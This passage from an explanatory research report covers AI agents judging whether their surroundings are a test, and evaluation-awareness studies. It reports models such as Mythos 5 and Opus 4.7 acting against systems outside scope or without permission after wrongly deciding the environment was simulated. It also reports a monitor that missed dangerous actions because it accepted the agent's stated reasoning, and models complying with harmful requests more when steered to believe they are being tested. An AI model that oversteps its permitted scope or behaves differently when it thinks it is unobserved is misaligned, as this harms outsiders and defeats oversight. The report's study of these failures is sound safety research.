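### Whether the verdict affected the actions

Anthropic also edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The evidence thus changed what the model wrote about the premise, but the share of continuations in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%.

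A blunter edit, which stated that the server was on the public internet and not a replica, did stop Mythos 5 from going ahead by the original route in every continuation, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 could therefore act on the truth only when it did not have to infer it.

The model's own recent activity also weakened the effect of its instructions. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This resembles Camassa and Shiller's experiment, in which earlier answers of "EU" outweighed an instruction to say "USA", except that here the competing pattern was a course of action.

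Opus 4.7 had a different false premise. Asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. These are the rates at which it went on to interact with the company's site after various edits:

| Added to the record | Interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
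| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The first addition made no difference because the model already took the company to be real. The other two concerned permission, and the model responded to them. So Opus 4.7 could assess, in the behavioural sense, whether it had permission, but only once it was shown the evidence. It raised the question in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

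The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens, but got the wrong answer. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, but in its own reasoning it read only 31% that way. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. If a check correctly identifies a real system only a quarter of the time, the earlier calculation gives an expected saving of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, barely enough to justify the check.

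This model eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped, which the first report presented as the behaviour Anthropic most wants to see. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the real name with an invented one, so the real name did have some effect.

Letting the model give up had a larger effect. In one variation, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, and it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its original target gone. Part of its error may therefore have come from a tendency to try to finish the task, since concluding that the internet was fake allowed it to continue.

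Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into English descriptions to look for signs that Mythos 5's activations were inconsistent with its words. Of 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, 44 had a description from the tool in which they were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

A false premise can also spread from one model to another. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to a monitor, another language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had apparently treated the claim that nothing was real as true because the claim appeared in the reasoning.

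### Real work that looks like a test

Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A model that always assumed it was in a simulation would have been right every time, so these runs can't show whether the models assess that premise unless there are also cases where the surroundings are real.

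*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations and coding sessions. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

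But a model can rank records well and still call too many of them tests. In a separate comparison, six models labeled real coding sessions as tests about half the time, so their threshold for that label was too low. If one session in a hundred were a test and a model flagged half of the real sessions as tests, at least 98% of its "test" labels would be wrong.

Most of the questions mention evaluation, which may have encouraged this error. Li and colleagues also asked models only about finished records. They did not measure how often a model comes to think of its own current task as a test, or whether it then behaves differently.

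One result suggests that the models rely partly on style when they judge whether a session is a test. All the judges found sessions with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the verdicts, mainly because of their writing styles, although an assistant's style is weak evidence of whether its user is real.

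### Recognizing a test or recognizing its style

Small models seem to rely on style the most when judging whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models whether prompts were tests, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details, such as made-up names. Near 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered.

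Stated reasons can be unreliable, but other evidence also suggests that the wording influenced the verdict. Rewriting the prompts to sound more like ordinary use changed the verdict 48% of the time on average.

Judging by style is reasonable because most tests look like tests. To find out whether a model does anything more, researchers have to separate style from purpose. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with 5,733 prompts that included both tests and real requests, each in benchmark and casual styles. For example, a multiple-choice question that a nurse needs answered for work would be a real request in benchmark style.

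On ordinary chat records, the best of the 37 open models had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On the crossed prompts, the best score was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. These two models responded to familiar formatting. They called nearly everything in benchmark style a test, so they recognized over 90% of the tests in that style but almost none of the real requests. All 37 models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger ones in EvalDetectBench.

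The networks may contain more information than their answers show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on reworded versions of others. The rewording lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. However, the rewording kept the meaning, so the probe could have been detecting the topic. They also cite Viliana Devbunova's finding that probes trained in the usual way mostly track format, but that training on pairs that separate format from purpose recovers a signal of purpose.

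Steering experiments provide some of the causal evidence about situational premises that the studies in the last section lacked. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards "test" at three layers, harmful requests succeeded more often. Pushing them towards "real use" made harmful requests succeed less often, and pushing activations in random directions had no such effect.

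Telling models about their situation in words gave a different result. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0%. It fell to 12.2% when models were told the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told a grader would assess the response. If the models had been responding to whether they were in a test, these two statements should have had different effects. Both statements may have worked as a general warning that the answer mattered.

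Nobody has run the crossed experiment on agents that can inspect their environment. To avoid putting outsiders at risk, researchers could use their own machines, with some on the public internet and others on a sealed network. They would present the task as a security exercise on half the machines of each kind and as routine maintenance on the rest. An agent that relies on how the task is presented would treat public and sealed machines alike, whereas one that assesses its situation would test the connection and act on the result. It would also do this more often when the researchers made the consequences of a mistake worse.
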